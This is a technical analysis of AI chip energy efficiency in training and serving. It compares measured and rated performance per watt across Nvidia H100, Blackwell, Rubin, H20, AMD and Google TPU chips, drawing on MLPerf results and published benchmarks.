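GPT-3 originally trained on 300 billion tokens. At 3.63 joules per token, that training would take about 300 megawatt-hours, or 12.6 days at a one-megawatt site. Llama 3 405B trained on 15 trillion tokens, which would take 37 gigawatt-hours at 8.8 joules per token. That is 4.2 years at a one-megawatt site, or 15 days at a 100-megawatt site. Failed runs and experiments would use additional energy.

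### Where four-fifths of the peak goes

On its data sheet, an H100 performs 1.41 trillion BF16 operations per joule. In the GPT-3 test it delivered 0.29 trillion useful ones per joule at the meter, about a fifth. The loss has two parts:

1.41 (peak) × 0.54 (utilisation) ÷ 2.6 (overhead) = 0.29 trillion FLOP per joule

Power used outside the chips accounts for more of the loss than idle arithmetic units do. Eliminating it would raise the useful work per joule 2.6-fold, while perfect utilisation would raise it 1.9-fold.

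At FP8, the H100 delivers 15% of its peak performance per joule. This smaller number format doubles the chip's maximum speed, but it cut the energy per token by only 32% because utilisation fell from 54% to 39.5%. When the arithmetic takes half as long, reading memory and exchanging data with other chips take up a larger share of each step.

An overhead of 2.6 means about 1.8 kilowatts of site power per H100. Each chip would need roughly that much if its eight-chip server drew its full rated 10.2 kilowatts and cooling and losses added 40%. Servers draw less than their rating during training. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combines meter readings from Brookhaven National Laboratory with data that the company Sustainable Metal Cloud submitted to MLPerf. While 64 servers trained GPT-3 175B, each drew 7.67 kilowatts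 on average, 75% of the rating. Even a stress test that ran every processor at full load reached only 8.4 kilowatts.

A server drawing 7.67 kilowatts needs 1.34 kilowatts per chip after adding 40% for cooling and losses, close to the 1.37 that SemiAnalysis uses in its newer work. At that power, training GPT-3 would take about 2.7 joules per token instead of 3.63, and a megawatt would be enough to process about 370,000 training tokens per second at BF16. The company's servers were immersed in liquid and needed no fans, which may have lowered their power draw, but an ordinary air-cooled server at Brookhaven drew nearly the same (7.79 kilowatts) when training a 13-billion-parameter Llama model.

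The 2.7-joule figure is the better estimate of the electricity a past run consumed. If a site's operator reserves the full rated power for every server, the site will hold fewer chips, and its output per megawatt of grid connection will be closer to what 3.63 joules implies.

A server that draws more power can use less energy overall if it finishes sooner. Brookhaven trained an image classifier twice on the same server, first with batches of 512 images and then with batches of 4,096. With the smaller batches, the server drew 4.6 kilowatts and took 26.8 hours, using 123 kilowatt-hours. With the larger batches, it drew 5.8 kilowatts but finished in 5.25 hours, using 30 kilowatt-hours, about a quarter as much.

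### What software added

In January 2024, a year after Nvidia began shipping H100s in volume, the same GPT-3 test reached only 34% utilisation at BF16. By December it reached 54%. According to SemiAnalysis, throughput rose 57% on the same chips because the routines for the main calculations became faster and the communication code occupied less of each chip. At FP8, utilisation rose from 29.5% to 39.5% and throughput rose 34%.

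If power stayed constant, the energy per token at BF16 fell from about 5.7 joules to 3.63. The real saving was probably a little smaller, since a busier chip draws more power. Still, one year of software work raised training output per watt by about as much as the 1.6-fold gain in peak BF16 speed per watt from H100 to B200. The gains then slowed. SemiAnalysis found that Llama 3 8B trained only slightly faster in April 2025 than in November 2024.

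Real training runs also tend to use chips less efficiently than well-tuned benchmarks do. Meta reported 41% utilisation when it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, and 38% in the stage that taught the model to handle long texts. At 41%, the 8.8 joules per token in the table would rise to about 11.6.

### The energy cost of adding chips

The energy effect of adding chips to a training run depends heavily on how the operator adds them. One way is to give each new chip its own share of a larger batch, so that every chip does as much work per step as before. When SemiAnalysis scaled Llama 3 405B from 576 to 2,304 chips this way, utilisation hardly changed. For Llama 3 70B at FP8, SemiAnalysis reports that energy per token rose 10% between 64 and 2,048 chips, though its figures for utilisation and household-equivalent energy use both imply 7%. At BF16 the loss was 1 to 2%.

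Dividing a fixed training job among more chips finishes it sooner but uses far more energy. Firmus' *MLPerf Training V4.0* gives metered results for fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, which means adapting the finished model to a new task. Firmus, the company behind Sustainable Metal Cloud, took the readings at the power shelves of its racks, according to its *Global leadership*. Eight H100s took 29.1 minutes and used 12.1 megajoules. Sixty-four took 5.4 minutes and used 20.6 megajoules, so eight times as many chips finished 5.4 times as fast on 70% more energy. Newkirk and colleagues list a run on 512 chips that took about two minutes and used 3.6 times the energy of the eight-chip run.

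For this reason, record training times are a bad guide to efficiency. In June 2026 Nvidia trained DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, to the MLPerf target in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GB300s. In November it reached the same target in 8.03 minutes on 1,024 GB300s. The larger system used twice as much chip time, although five months of software improvements may explain some of the difference. Real training runs last weeks and use huge batches, so they lose much less efficiency.

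### Measured energy on the A100, H100 and H200

Direct measurements of training energy on two chip generations are rare. Huber, Kieckhefen and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training*, trained FourCastNet, a weather-forecasting model, on Nvidia's A100 (the generation before the H100) and on the H100. With four chips, the A100s took 140 hours and used 120.7 kilowatt-hours, while the H100s took 105 hours and used 115.6 kilowatt-hours. The H100s were a third faster but used only 4% less energy. With 16 and 32 chips, the difference in energy was under 1%.

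Even the 4% is doubtful, because the A100 total includes the energy used by the servers' main memory, which Huber and colleagues could not measure on the H100 machines. Elsewhere in their tests, main memory accounted for as much as 4% of the total.

The H100 should have been much more efficient, since its peak BF16 speed per rated watt is 1.8 times the A100's. But each H100 drew only about 275 watts, including a share of the server's processors, while the chip alone is rated at 700 watts. The H100s spent most of their time waiting, and Huber and colleagues suspect that loading the weather data was a large part of the reason. Their result is good evidence that a faster chip saves no energy when something else limits training speed, but weak evidence about language models, which keep an H100 far busier.

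A closer test comes from the Erlangen National High Performance Computing Center in Germany. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) reports the speed and measured chip power of the H100, the H200 and AMD's MI300X while they trained Llama 3 8B under a series of power limits. At 700 watts, the H200 processed 13% more tokens than the H100. The H100s were a version with half the H200's memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth bought very little, as one would expect of a task limited by arithmetic. (The absolute speeds, which the paper labels as per chip, would require 1.5 times the H100's peak. They look like totals for four chips, which would put utilisation at a plausible 37%. The ratios hold either way.)

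Lowering the power limit from 700 to 400 watts slowed the H100 by only 18%. If the chips drew exactly what the limit allowed, they processed 1.44 times as many tokens per joule at 400 watts. The H100 trained most efficiently at 400 watts and the H200 at 500, and at those settings the H100 was slightly more efficient.

Output per watt rises less for the whole site than for the chip alone, because the rest of the server keeps drawing power. Suppose the other equipment takes 300 watts per chip at either setting. Total power then falls 30%, from 1,000 to 700 watts, while output falls 18%, so the gain in output per watt shrinks from 1.44-fold to 1.17-fold. The operator would also have to buy 43% more chips to use the same total power.

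### From Hopper to Blackwell

MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. Companies may also submit energy readings, but hardly any do. In the June 2025 round, the first with large Blackwell systems, only Lenovo did, and the head of MLPerf called energy efficiency "an increasingly critical issue in need of accurate measurement" (MLCommons, 2025).

Genkina's *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* reports the only Blackwell energy measurement from that round, giving 6.11 gigajoules for fine-tuning a language model on two chips. That figure is wrong. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, using that much energy would take more than three weeks, for a job that eight H100s finish in half an hour. The unit was probably megajoules. If so, and if the task was the same Llama 2 fine-tuning, the two Blackwells used half as much energy as Firmus's eight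 H100s. Newer software and fewer chips would have contributed to the saving.

Times for the same task suggest a similar gain. Lambda's *MLPerf Training v5.1* lists 1.598 minutes for a rack of 72 GB200s, or 115 chip-minutes. Firmus's 64 H100s took 346 chip-minutes a year earlier. Each GB200 was therefore 3 times as fast as an H100. Its rated power is 1.7 times as high, so it did about 1.75 times as much work per rated watt. Its peak FP8 speed per rated watt is only 1.5 times the H100's, so the rest of the gain must have come from better software, a smaller number format or the rack's faster network.

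Lambda's own rack of GB300s finished in 1.26 minutes, 27% faster than the GB200s. Per rated watt, the gain was 9%, and Lambda used software five months newer. Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*, on the June 2026 round, reports that GB300s trained up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200s, partly because of their higher power limit. Per rated watt, they trained up to about 1.4 times as fast.

Early results for a new chip generation can also be too pessimistic. In August 2025 SemiAnalysis wrote that nobody had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks, because the software was immature and the copper connections inside the racks kept failing. By November 2026 Nvidia was running MLPerf on 10,240 GB300s at once.

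### Rubin against Blackwell

Rubin first appeared in MLPerf Training in November 2026. Nvidia (2026) compared Rubin's results with its own GB300 results on seven tasks, using the same number of chips for both. The last two columns show the speed-up divided by the ratio of rated power, one column for each of the two ratings in circulation.

| Task | Chips | Speed-up per chip | Per rated watt (Rubin at 1,800 W) | Per rated watt (Rubin at 2,300 W) |
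|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 1,024 | 1.94 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 64 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 72 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| FLUX.1 (images) | 72 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.5 397B reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| DLRMv4 (recommendations) | 128 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

At the higher rating, only DeepSeek-V3 shows a clear gain. The same is true using the site power that SemiAnalysis allots to each chip, which is 3.36 kilowatts for a Rubin and 2.12 for a GB300. By those figures, a megawatt of Rubins would train DeepSeek-V3 about 1.2 times as fast as a megawatt of GB300s, and would train the other six models no faster.

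*NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports these results alongside the more than tenfold gain per watt in agent serving, described in the previous section. Rubin's large memory bandwidth helps most when chips are waiting for memory, which rarely happens in training. DeepSeek-V3 probably gained more than the other models because its experts are spread across many chips and so benefit from Rubin's faster network.

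Nobody has published Rubin's energy use in these tests. If the chips drew less than their rated power, the gains per watt were larger than the table suggests. Rubin's software is also new. Nvidia says reruns with a later version were faster on three of the seven tasks, but MLCommons has not verified those results. The H100's first two years suggest that Rubin's software will improve further, but GB300 software is still improving too.

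### Training in 4-bit formats

Until recently, developers trained at 16 bits, or at 8 bits for part of the work. The latest MLPerf rounds include training in 4-bit formats, and Nvidia has used its version, NVFP4, to train Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters. MLPerf provides some check on accuracy, because a run counts only if the model reaches the required quality. But the runs last minutes, which is too short to reveal rounding errors that build up over trillions of tokens.

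The energy saving from 4-bit training is unknown because the published results cover only speed. It may be smaller than the rise in peak speed suggests. On the H100, FP8 doubled the peak but raised output per joule only 1.5-fold. Similarly, Rubin's peak is 2.3 times the GB300's at FP4 and 3.5 times at FP8, but no task ran more than twice as fast.

AMD's gain from 4-bit training looks larger. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), AMD reports that the MI355X, using a 4-bit format, fine-tuned Llama 2 70B 3.5 times as fast as the MI300X did with an 8-bit one. AMD rates the chips at 1,400 and 750 watts, so the gain per rated watt is about 1.9-fold. That gain reflects a new chip, a smaller format and better software, and AMD's software had much room to improve. In the Erlangen tests, a 750-watt MI300X trained Llama 3 8B at 56% of the speed of a 700-watt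 H100, although the MI300X's specifications are as good or better.

AMD's MI325X did not improve training speed per watt over the MI300X. Genkina reports that it trained 30% faster than the MI300X and about as fast as Nvidia's H200, but AMD rates it at 1,000 watts, a third more than the MI300X and 43% more than the H200.

### Google's TPUs

Google (2026) published ten results in the November round, some on its Ironwood TPUs and some on Nvidia chips. The new reinforcement-learning task is the most useful for comparison. In this task, a model writes code, receives a score and learns from it, so the system must generate text and train at the same time. Eastmoney's *谷歌云公布了第七代Ironwood TPU的10项测试结果* (2026) reports that 640 Ironwoods reached the target in 18.02 minutes and that the training chips spent less than 3% of the time waiting. Nvidia reached the target in 10.44 minutes with 1,024 Rubins.

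Training took 11,500 chip-minutes on Ironwood and 10,700 on Rubin, so Ironwood would have used less energy if each chip drew less than 93% of a Rubin's power. The comparison somewhat favors Google's Ironwood, because the larger Rubin system spent more time on coordination. With 64 chips, Rubin would probably have needed fewer than 10,700 chip-minutes.

The next table collects the comparisons between chips. Only the first row rests on energy readings for both chips.

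| Comparison | Task | Speed per chip | Work per watt | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 ÷ A100 | FourCastNet | 1.33 | 1.04 | Energy measured, chips and processors |
| H200 ÷ H100 | Llama 3 8B | 1.13 | 1.13 | Speed at a 700 W limit |
| MI300X ÷ H100 | Llama 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.52 | Speed at each chip's highest limit |
| GB200 ÷ H100 | Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 3.0 | 1.75 | Speed, rated power |
| GB300 ÷ GB200 | Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 1.27 | 1.09 | Speed, rated power |
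| GB300 ÷ GB200 | Best MLPerf result | 1.6 | 1.4 | Speed, rated power |
| Rubin ÷ GB300 | DeepSeek-V3 | 1.94 | 1.2 to 1.5 | Speed, rated power |
| Rubin ÷ GB300 | Six other tasks | 1.4 to 1.6 | 0.9 to 1.2 | Speed, rated power |
| MI325X ÷ MI300X | Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 1.3 | 1.0 | Speed, rated power |
| MI355X ÷ MI300X | Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 3.5 | 1.9 | Speed, rated power |

### Training and serving in one unit

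Training and serving can't be compared directly in joules per token, because training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic per parameter as generating one, and the models differ in size. Useful FLOP per joule corrects for both differences. The serving figures come from Chung and colleagues' tests of Qwen 3 32B on a B200. At two operations per parameter, generating a token takes 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.

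Their joules are those of the chip alone, whereas SemiAnalysis counts the whole site. Dividing SemiAnalysis's 3.63 joules by the overhead of 2.6 leaves 1.4 joules at the chip, which makes the figures comparable:

| Work (all at BF16) | Chip | Chip energy per token (J) | Useful FLOP per joule | Share of the chip's peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-3 175B | H100 | 1.4 | 7.5 × 10¹¹ | 53% |
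| Conversation, Qwen 3 32B | B200 | 0.151 | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 19% |
| Science questions, Qwen 3 32B | B200 | 0.312 | 2.1 × 10¹¹ | 9% |

Training on the older chip did 1.8 times as much useful arithmetic per joule as serving conversations on the newer one, and 3.7 times as much as answering the science questions. Relative to each chip's peak performance, the gaps are wider, at about three times and six times.

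Two of the assumptions behind the training figure make the gap look smaller than it is. The calculation assumes the H100 draws its full 700 watts, and a lower draw would raise its useful work per joule. The serving figures are also best cases that assume full batches.

An omission on the serving side has the opposite effect. Chung and colleagues divide all the energy by the tokens generated, so the computation used to read prompts isn't counted as useful work. If the prompts in conversation were as long as the answers, counting it would double the useful work per joule, to 38% of peak. The science figure is less affected, because the answers averaged about 7,000 tokens and were probably much longer than the questions. Including attention would raise the science figure by roughly a tenth.

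The common unit also makes it possible to compare training and generation for a single model, Qwen 3 32B. Training it on one token takes 1.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A B200 that reached the same 53% of its peak FLOP per joule would use 0.16 joules, about as much as for generating a token in conversation and half as much as for a token of a long science answer. At 40%, it would use 0.21 joules. Training needs three times as much arithmetic per token as generation, but the chip does it so much more efficiently that the energy per token is about the same.

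## When does better peak performance per watt fail to deliver?

Better peak performance per watt does not bring a matching gain in useful work per watt when something other than arithmetic speed limits a chip. The chip may be waiting for memory, starting thousands of small operations, or running software not yet tuned for it. Estimates based on peak performance can then be far off. Nvidia's B300 ran one image classifier at less than a fifth of the older B200's speed, although the two chips have similar peak speeds. Nvidia's H20 has about a quarter of the H100's peak FLOP/s per rated watt but more than twice its memory bandwidth per rated watt, so it can be the better chip for some kinds of text generation.

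### The B300 against the B200

*Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, University of Chicago, 2026) compares the B200 with the B300, the version of the GB300's chip that Nvidia sells in eight-chip servers. The comparison used two clusters, one from Lenovo and one from Schmidt Sciences, each with both kinds of server. The two chips have about the same memory bandwidth, and the B300's rated power is 1,100 watts, 10% above the B200's. If the B300's BF16 peak lies between those of the B200 and the GB300, its peak per rated watt is close to the B200's, at 0.91 to 1.01 times as much.

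The group ran four image models at BF16 with batches of 64 to 8,192 images. They loaded the images into the chips' memory before timing began, so slow storage could not affect the results. They sampled the power of one chip 20 times a second and assumed the other seven drew about the same. The table gives the best results for eight chips on the Lenovo cluster. The EfficientNet energy figures are calculated from the model's speed and power.

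| Model | B200 (images/s) | B300 (images/s) | B300 ÷ B200 | B200 power (% of rated) | B300 power (% of rated) | B200 (images/J) | B300 (images/J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large | 39,500 | 47,700 | 1.21 | 97 | 95 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 45,800 | 39,000 | 0.85 | 65 | 57 | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 110,700 | 35,600 | 0.32 | 80 | 53 | 17.3 | 7.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 52,900 | 9,400 | 0.18 | 76 | 36 | 8.8 | 2.9 |

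ViT-Large is a vision transformer, which spends most of its time on a few large matrix multiplications. The other three are convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Base do this in many small operations. The pattern was the same in training. The B300 trained ViT-Large 16% faster than the B200, but ResNet-50 at a third of the B200's speed.

The B300's lead over the B200 on ViT-Large is less certain than its deficit on the convolutional networks. B300 throughput differed by no more than 1.1% between the two clusters on every image model, but Schmidt's B200s ran ViT-Large at 44,900 images per second, 14% faster than Lenovo's. Against Schmidt's B200s, the B300's lead is only about 6%.

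Zand and colleagues take the low power draw as a sign that the B300 sat idle between operations. They suggest that the server's main processor may have taken too long to launch each small operation, or that Nvidia's convolution software may not yet have been tuned for the B300. They could not distinguish between these explanations with their data. As a test, they propose recording all the operations of a forward pass and launching them as a single unit, which removes nearly all the launch time. If the B300 were still slow, launch time could not be the cause.

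Zand and colleagues' batch-size results already seem to favour the software explanation. Launching an operation takes about as long for 8,192 images as for 64, so large batches should have made this delay negligible, but the deficit persisted at every batch size. The power readings are weaker evidence. Zand and colleagues write that a chip limited by arithmetic or bandwidth uses its full power budget, but *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) found that chips serving language models draw well below their rated power because decode is limited by memory. Low power draw therefore doesn't show whether a chip is idle between operations or waiting for data during them.

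The type of model also doesn't reliably predict whether a newer chip will train it faster. Pangu-Weather, a weather-forecasting model, is a transformer, but eight B300s trained it at an eighth of the speed of eight B200s. With four chips of each kind and a slightly larger batch, the B300s were 2.6 times slower. In another test, a B300 trained a model of molecular motion 3.2 times more slowly than an A100, a chip two generations older. Zand and colleagues conclude that the size of the individual operations matters more than the type of model.

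### Language models and software builds

On Llama 3 70B, the B200s generated 24 to 27% more tokens per second than the B300s. This test used only 150 prompts, with answers of up to 256 tokens, so it probably made little use of the B300's extra memory. The group ran each configuration only once, but the gap is much larger than the 2 to 4% variation they found in spot checks. In Schmidt's tests on the smaller Llama 3 8B at FP8, the B300s were 19% faster than the B200s.

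LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026) reports that the newer GB300s processed DeepSeek R1 requests with long inputs (128,000 tokens) up to 1.53 times as fast as GB200s. That is a 1.31-fold gain per rated watt. Part of the speedup came from the circuits that calculate exponentials for attention, which are twice as fast on the GB300 but aren't counted in peak FLOP/s.

Software can affect performance as much as the choice of chip. The B300 servers in the two Chicago clusters had identical chips, but Lenovo's ran a development build of the serving program vLLM and Schmidt's ran a finished release. With Llama 3 8B, Lenovo's server took 2.1 times as long as Schmidt's to produce the first token. Switching to FP8 raised throughput by 19% on Schmidt's server but only 7% on Lenovo's. A buyer who tested only the Lenovo server could have blamed the chip for the slow first token and the small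 gain from FP8.

A software update can have a similar effect on an established chip. SemiAnalysis' *SGLang 0.5.6 on B200 DeepSeek R1 FP4* reports that one release of a serving program made B200s up to 1.8 times as fast when handling four or eight requests at a time. Before the update, the chips sat idle while the program scheduled each step. With 64 requests at a time, the arithmetic units were already almost fully used, so the gain was only 3%.

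### Why halving the precision need not save energy

Because FP8 doubles the peak speed of BF16 and halves the data, it should save energy whether arithmetic or memory is the limit. Chung and colleagues found that it often doesn't. They compared FP8 and BF16 versions of the same models at equal batch sizes:

| Batch size | FP8 used less energy | Change in energy per token (range) | Median | FP8 was faster | Median change in time per token |
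|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | +13 to +56% | +30% | 1 of 7 | +7% |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | −12 to +32% | +1% | 11 of 13 | −12% |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −29 to 0% | −11% | 11 of 12 | −11% |

FP8 adds work because the chip has to convert each layer's inputs to 8 bits and rescale the results, and these steps do little arithmetic per byte moved. In a small batch, the matrix multiplications are too short for the time FP8 saves on them to make up for the extra steps. The FP8 units also sit idle for a larger share of the time, while the chip continues to draw static power.

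The saving in memory traffic helps less than expected because a chip processing a small batch does not read memory at full speed. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* found that an H100 serving one request reached only 27% of its peak bandwidth, while the L4, a much smaller Nvidia chip, reached about 81%. Peak bandwidth, like peak FLOP/s, can therefore overstate how fast a chip runs in practice.

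The H100 also wastes capacity on small matrices. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) explains that the chip's matrix instruction always processes 64 rows at once. If each request supplies one row, a batch of 16 fills only a quarter of them. Programmers can reduce the waste by swapping the roles of the two matrices. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of about 8% from this swap with two or four requests per chip.

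In the middle row of the table, FP8 was faster in 11 of 13 comparisons but used less energy in only 6. The chips must have drawn more power in the other five, so running faster does not always save energy. Even in the largest batches, the median energy saving was 11%, or 1.12 times as many tokens per joule, far short of the doubling in peak FLOP/s per watt. The saving may be greater on fully loaded chips, where Yang and Armour measured a saving of roughly a quarter.

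### Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States tightened its export rules in 2023. Zhang and colleagues list speeds of 148 trillion FLOP/s at BF16 and 296 trillion at FP8, 96 gigabytes of memory, and 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives the same BF16 and memory figures and a rated power of 400 watts.

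| | H20 | H100 | H20 ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (trillion FLOP/s per W) | 0.37 | 1.41 | 0.26 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s per kW) | 10.0 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Memory (GB per kW) | 240 | 114 | 2.1 |

Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) wrote in November that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at serving language models. They presumably meant the H20, which has 19% more bandwidth than the H100. The chip was not yet in mass production, so the figure was probably calculated rather than measured.

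Better evidence comes from Meng and Pan (2026), in *GQLA*. They timed two kinds of attention on the H20-3e, a version of the H20 with a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, and on the H800, a Chinese-market version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed and bandwidth. One was grouped attention, in which several heads share a cache entry, and the other was DeepSeek's latent attention, which needs far more arithmetic for each byte read. A simple formula, known as the roofline model, gives the highest speed a chip can reach on each:

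attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

| Attention | FLOP per byte | H800 limit (trillion FLOP/s) | H20-3e limit (trillion FLOP/s) | H20-3e ÷ H800, calculated | H20-3e ÷ H800, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped | 16 | 54 (memory) | 77 (memory) | 1.43 | 1.35 |
| Latent | 242 | 811 (memory) | 148 (arithmetic) | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Peak FLOP/s alone would give a ratio of 0.15 in both rows, which is nearly right for latent attention but wrong by a factor of nine for grouped attention. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) estimates the cost of generating text on several chips and also finds that DeepSeek-V3, which uses latent attention, suits the H800, while models with grouped attention, such as Qwen3, suit the H20.

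The same formula gives a break-even point of about 77 operations per byte at BF16, below which the H20 outperforms the H100 per rated watt. For reading parameters, this corresponds to a batch of about 77 requests.

A complete model also contains expert layers, which an operator with many users can run in large batches. Zhang and colleagues served DeepSeek-R1 on H20s and reached 16,500 input tokens per second per eight-chip prefill server and 5,700 output tokens per second per decode server. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second for servers of eight H100s. The H100s were 3.2 times as fast in prefill and 3.9 times as fast in decode. Per rated watt, they were 1.8 and 2.2 times as fast.

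With this model, the H100 delivers more per watt than the H20, but its lead is smaller than the 3.8-fold gap in peak FLOP/s per watt. Ranking the chips by bandwidth per watt would wrongly put the H20 ahead. The comparison somewhat favours the H100s because their inputs were shorter, at 2,000 tokens against 4,096 for the H20s.

Arithmetic speed hardly matters when a site serves one request at a time. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) compares the B300 with a 141-gigabyte H20. In the formats used, the B300 has 45.6 times the peak FLOP/s and 1.67 times the bandwidth, but its best result was only 1.42 times as fast, at 384 tokens per second against 271. The H20 therefore produced more tokens per rated watt, unless it is rated above about 775 watts, almost twice the rating of the 96-gigabyte version. Larger batches would be more efficient on either chip, and the B300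 has much more arithmetic capacity to use on them.

None of these tests measured the H20's power draw, and comparisons based on rated power probably overstate its relative efficiency at small batch sizes. *RPU* (2026) found that an H100 drew only 34% of its rated power, or about 240 watts, during decode with few requests. If the H20 draws a larger share of its rated power, its advantage in tokens per joule is smaller than one would estimate from the table of specifications.

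### Sparsity in headline figures

Some headline figures count operations that the chip skips. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* gives the BF16 peak of the H100 NVL, a variant of the H100, as 835 trillion FLOP/s, or 1,671 trillion with sparsity. The standard H100's BF16 peak with sparsity is 1,979 trillion, the same as its dense FP8 peak, so a quoted peak of 1,979 trillion could be either. Using the sparse peak also halves the apparent utilisation, so a training run at 54% of the dense peak would be at 27% of the sparse one.

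The current example is Rubin, whose dense FP4 peak at 2,300 watts is 15.2 trillion FLOP/s per watt, 1.4 times the GB300's. Comparing Rubin's advertised sparse peak, 21.7 trillion per watt, with the GB300's dense peak would make the gain look twofold.

Ibarra and colleagues explain how Rubin applies sparsity in attention. The chip first uses all the values to calculate a score for every earlier token. It then keeps two of every four scores and uses only those to combine the stored information about the tokens. The multiplications in these two steps take about the same amount of arithmetic. If the second runs twice as fast, their total time falls by a quarter, so this part of attention speeds up by at most a third.

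Decode may gain even less from sparsity, because memory usually limits its speed. Ibarra and colleagues describe Feynman, the generation after Rubin, as having instructions that avoid loading skipped values, which suggests that Rubin still loads them. They also write that CoreWeave's measurements of Rubin do not appear to use sparsity, so Rubin's measured gains in serving probably come from other improvements. The dense figure is the safer basis for comparisons until developers use sparsity in ordinary service.

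### Where the metric works

Peak performance per watt best predicts actual efficiency in large matrix multiplications. For these, *RPU* measured about one picojoule per BF16 operation on an H100, or about 1 trillion FLOP per joule, which is 71% of the figure implied by the data sheet. In training, the metric roughly predicted the gain from the H100 to Blackwell: it implied a 1.5-fold gain at FP8, and the gain in fine-tuning was about 1.75-fold. But it overstated Rubin's gain over the GB300, implying a 2.1-fold gain at 2,300 watts when the gain in training was 1.2-fold at best.

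Better peak performance per watt helps only if the peak is for the number format the work uses. Scientific programs often need 64-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia cut back in the B300. Each B200 can perform 37 trillion 64-bit operations per second and each B300 only 1.25 trillion, a 30-fold difference. In Zand and colleagues' test of Quantum ESPRESSO, a program that calculates the properties of materials, the main calculation ran 16 times more slowly on the B300 than on the B200. The 64-bit peaks overstated the gap by a factor of two but correctly indicated a large one, which could not have been predicted from the peaks for AI formats.

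Peak performance per watt can be a poor predictor even for workloads heavy in arithmetic. Image and video generators use the arithmetic units much more intensively than language models do during decode. Based on peak BF16 speed per watt, a B200 should produce 1.6 times as much output per joule as an H100. Chung and colleagues measured median energy savings of only 15% for images and 4% for video, or 1.18 and 1.04 times as much output per joule. They note that models small enough to fit comfortably on one H100 underuse a B200. This may explain the image result better than the video result, since generating video takes far more computation.

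Changes in utilisation distort long trends in peak performance per watt less than comparisons between two chips. If utilisation halves between an old chip and a new one, the metric overstates the gain twofold. The resulting error in the growth rate is about 7% a year over ten years, but 41% a year over two. Even long trends in peak FLOP/s are unsuitable for decode, because peak FLOP/s keeps growing faster than memory bandwidth. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) puts growth at about threefold every two years for peak FLOP/s and 1.6-fold for bandwidth. If both rates lasted ten years, the ratio of peak FLOP/s to bandwidth would increase 23-fold.

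### Which extra numbers help

Comparing chips by memory bandwidth per watt instead of peak FLOP/s per watt corrects the largest errors for decode. For any workload whose arithmetic intensity is known, dividing both terms of the roofline formula by rated power gives the attainable FLOP/s per watt. A forecaster who knows only that a site serves chatbots can at least calculate this figure for a small batch and a large one.

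Memory capacity limits batch size. Nvidia advertises the H200 as 1.9 times as fast as the H100 on Llama 2 70B, although it has the same peak FLOP/s and 1.4 times the memory bandwidth. Much of the gain beyond 1.4 times probably comes from fitting more requests into the larger memory.

The speed of the links between chips matters once a model spans several servers. Zhang and colleagues spread DeepSeek-R1's experts over 16 or 32 H20s. With 16 chips, about half the traffic between experts stayed inside a server, compared with a quarter with 32 chips. At 32 requests per chip, the larger group produced 13% fewer tokens per chip.

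Slow links and small memory can also cancel out the advantage of a higher peak speed. In *MegaScale-Infer*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared the H20 with the L40S, an Nvidia chip with 2.4 times the H20's peak BF16 speed. Two common serving programs generated text faster on the H20. The L40S has a fifth of the H20's memory bandwidth. It also has half the memory, so each model had to be split across several servers connected by slower links.

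Measured utilisation captures the remaining effects, including immature software and operations too small to fill a chip. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), an L40S beat an H100 when generating 32 answers at once with a small model at 32-bit precision. The H100 has more than twice the L40S's bandwidth, and the roofline formula also puts it ahead, but the task was too small to occupy most of the chip. A utilisation figure applies only to the software used to measure it. Zand and colleagues advise buyers to test a new chip on two independently run systems, or to record the exact version of every program.

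With measurements from the chip itself, a few quantities can predict energy closely. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, use this formula:

energy per token = c + a × parameter data + b × cache data + p × time

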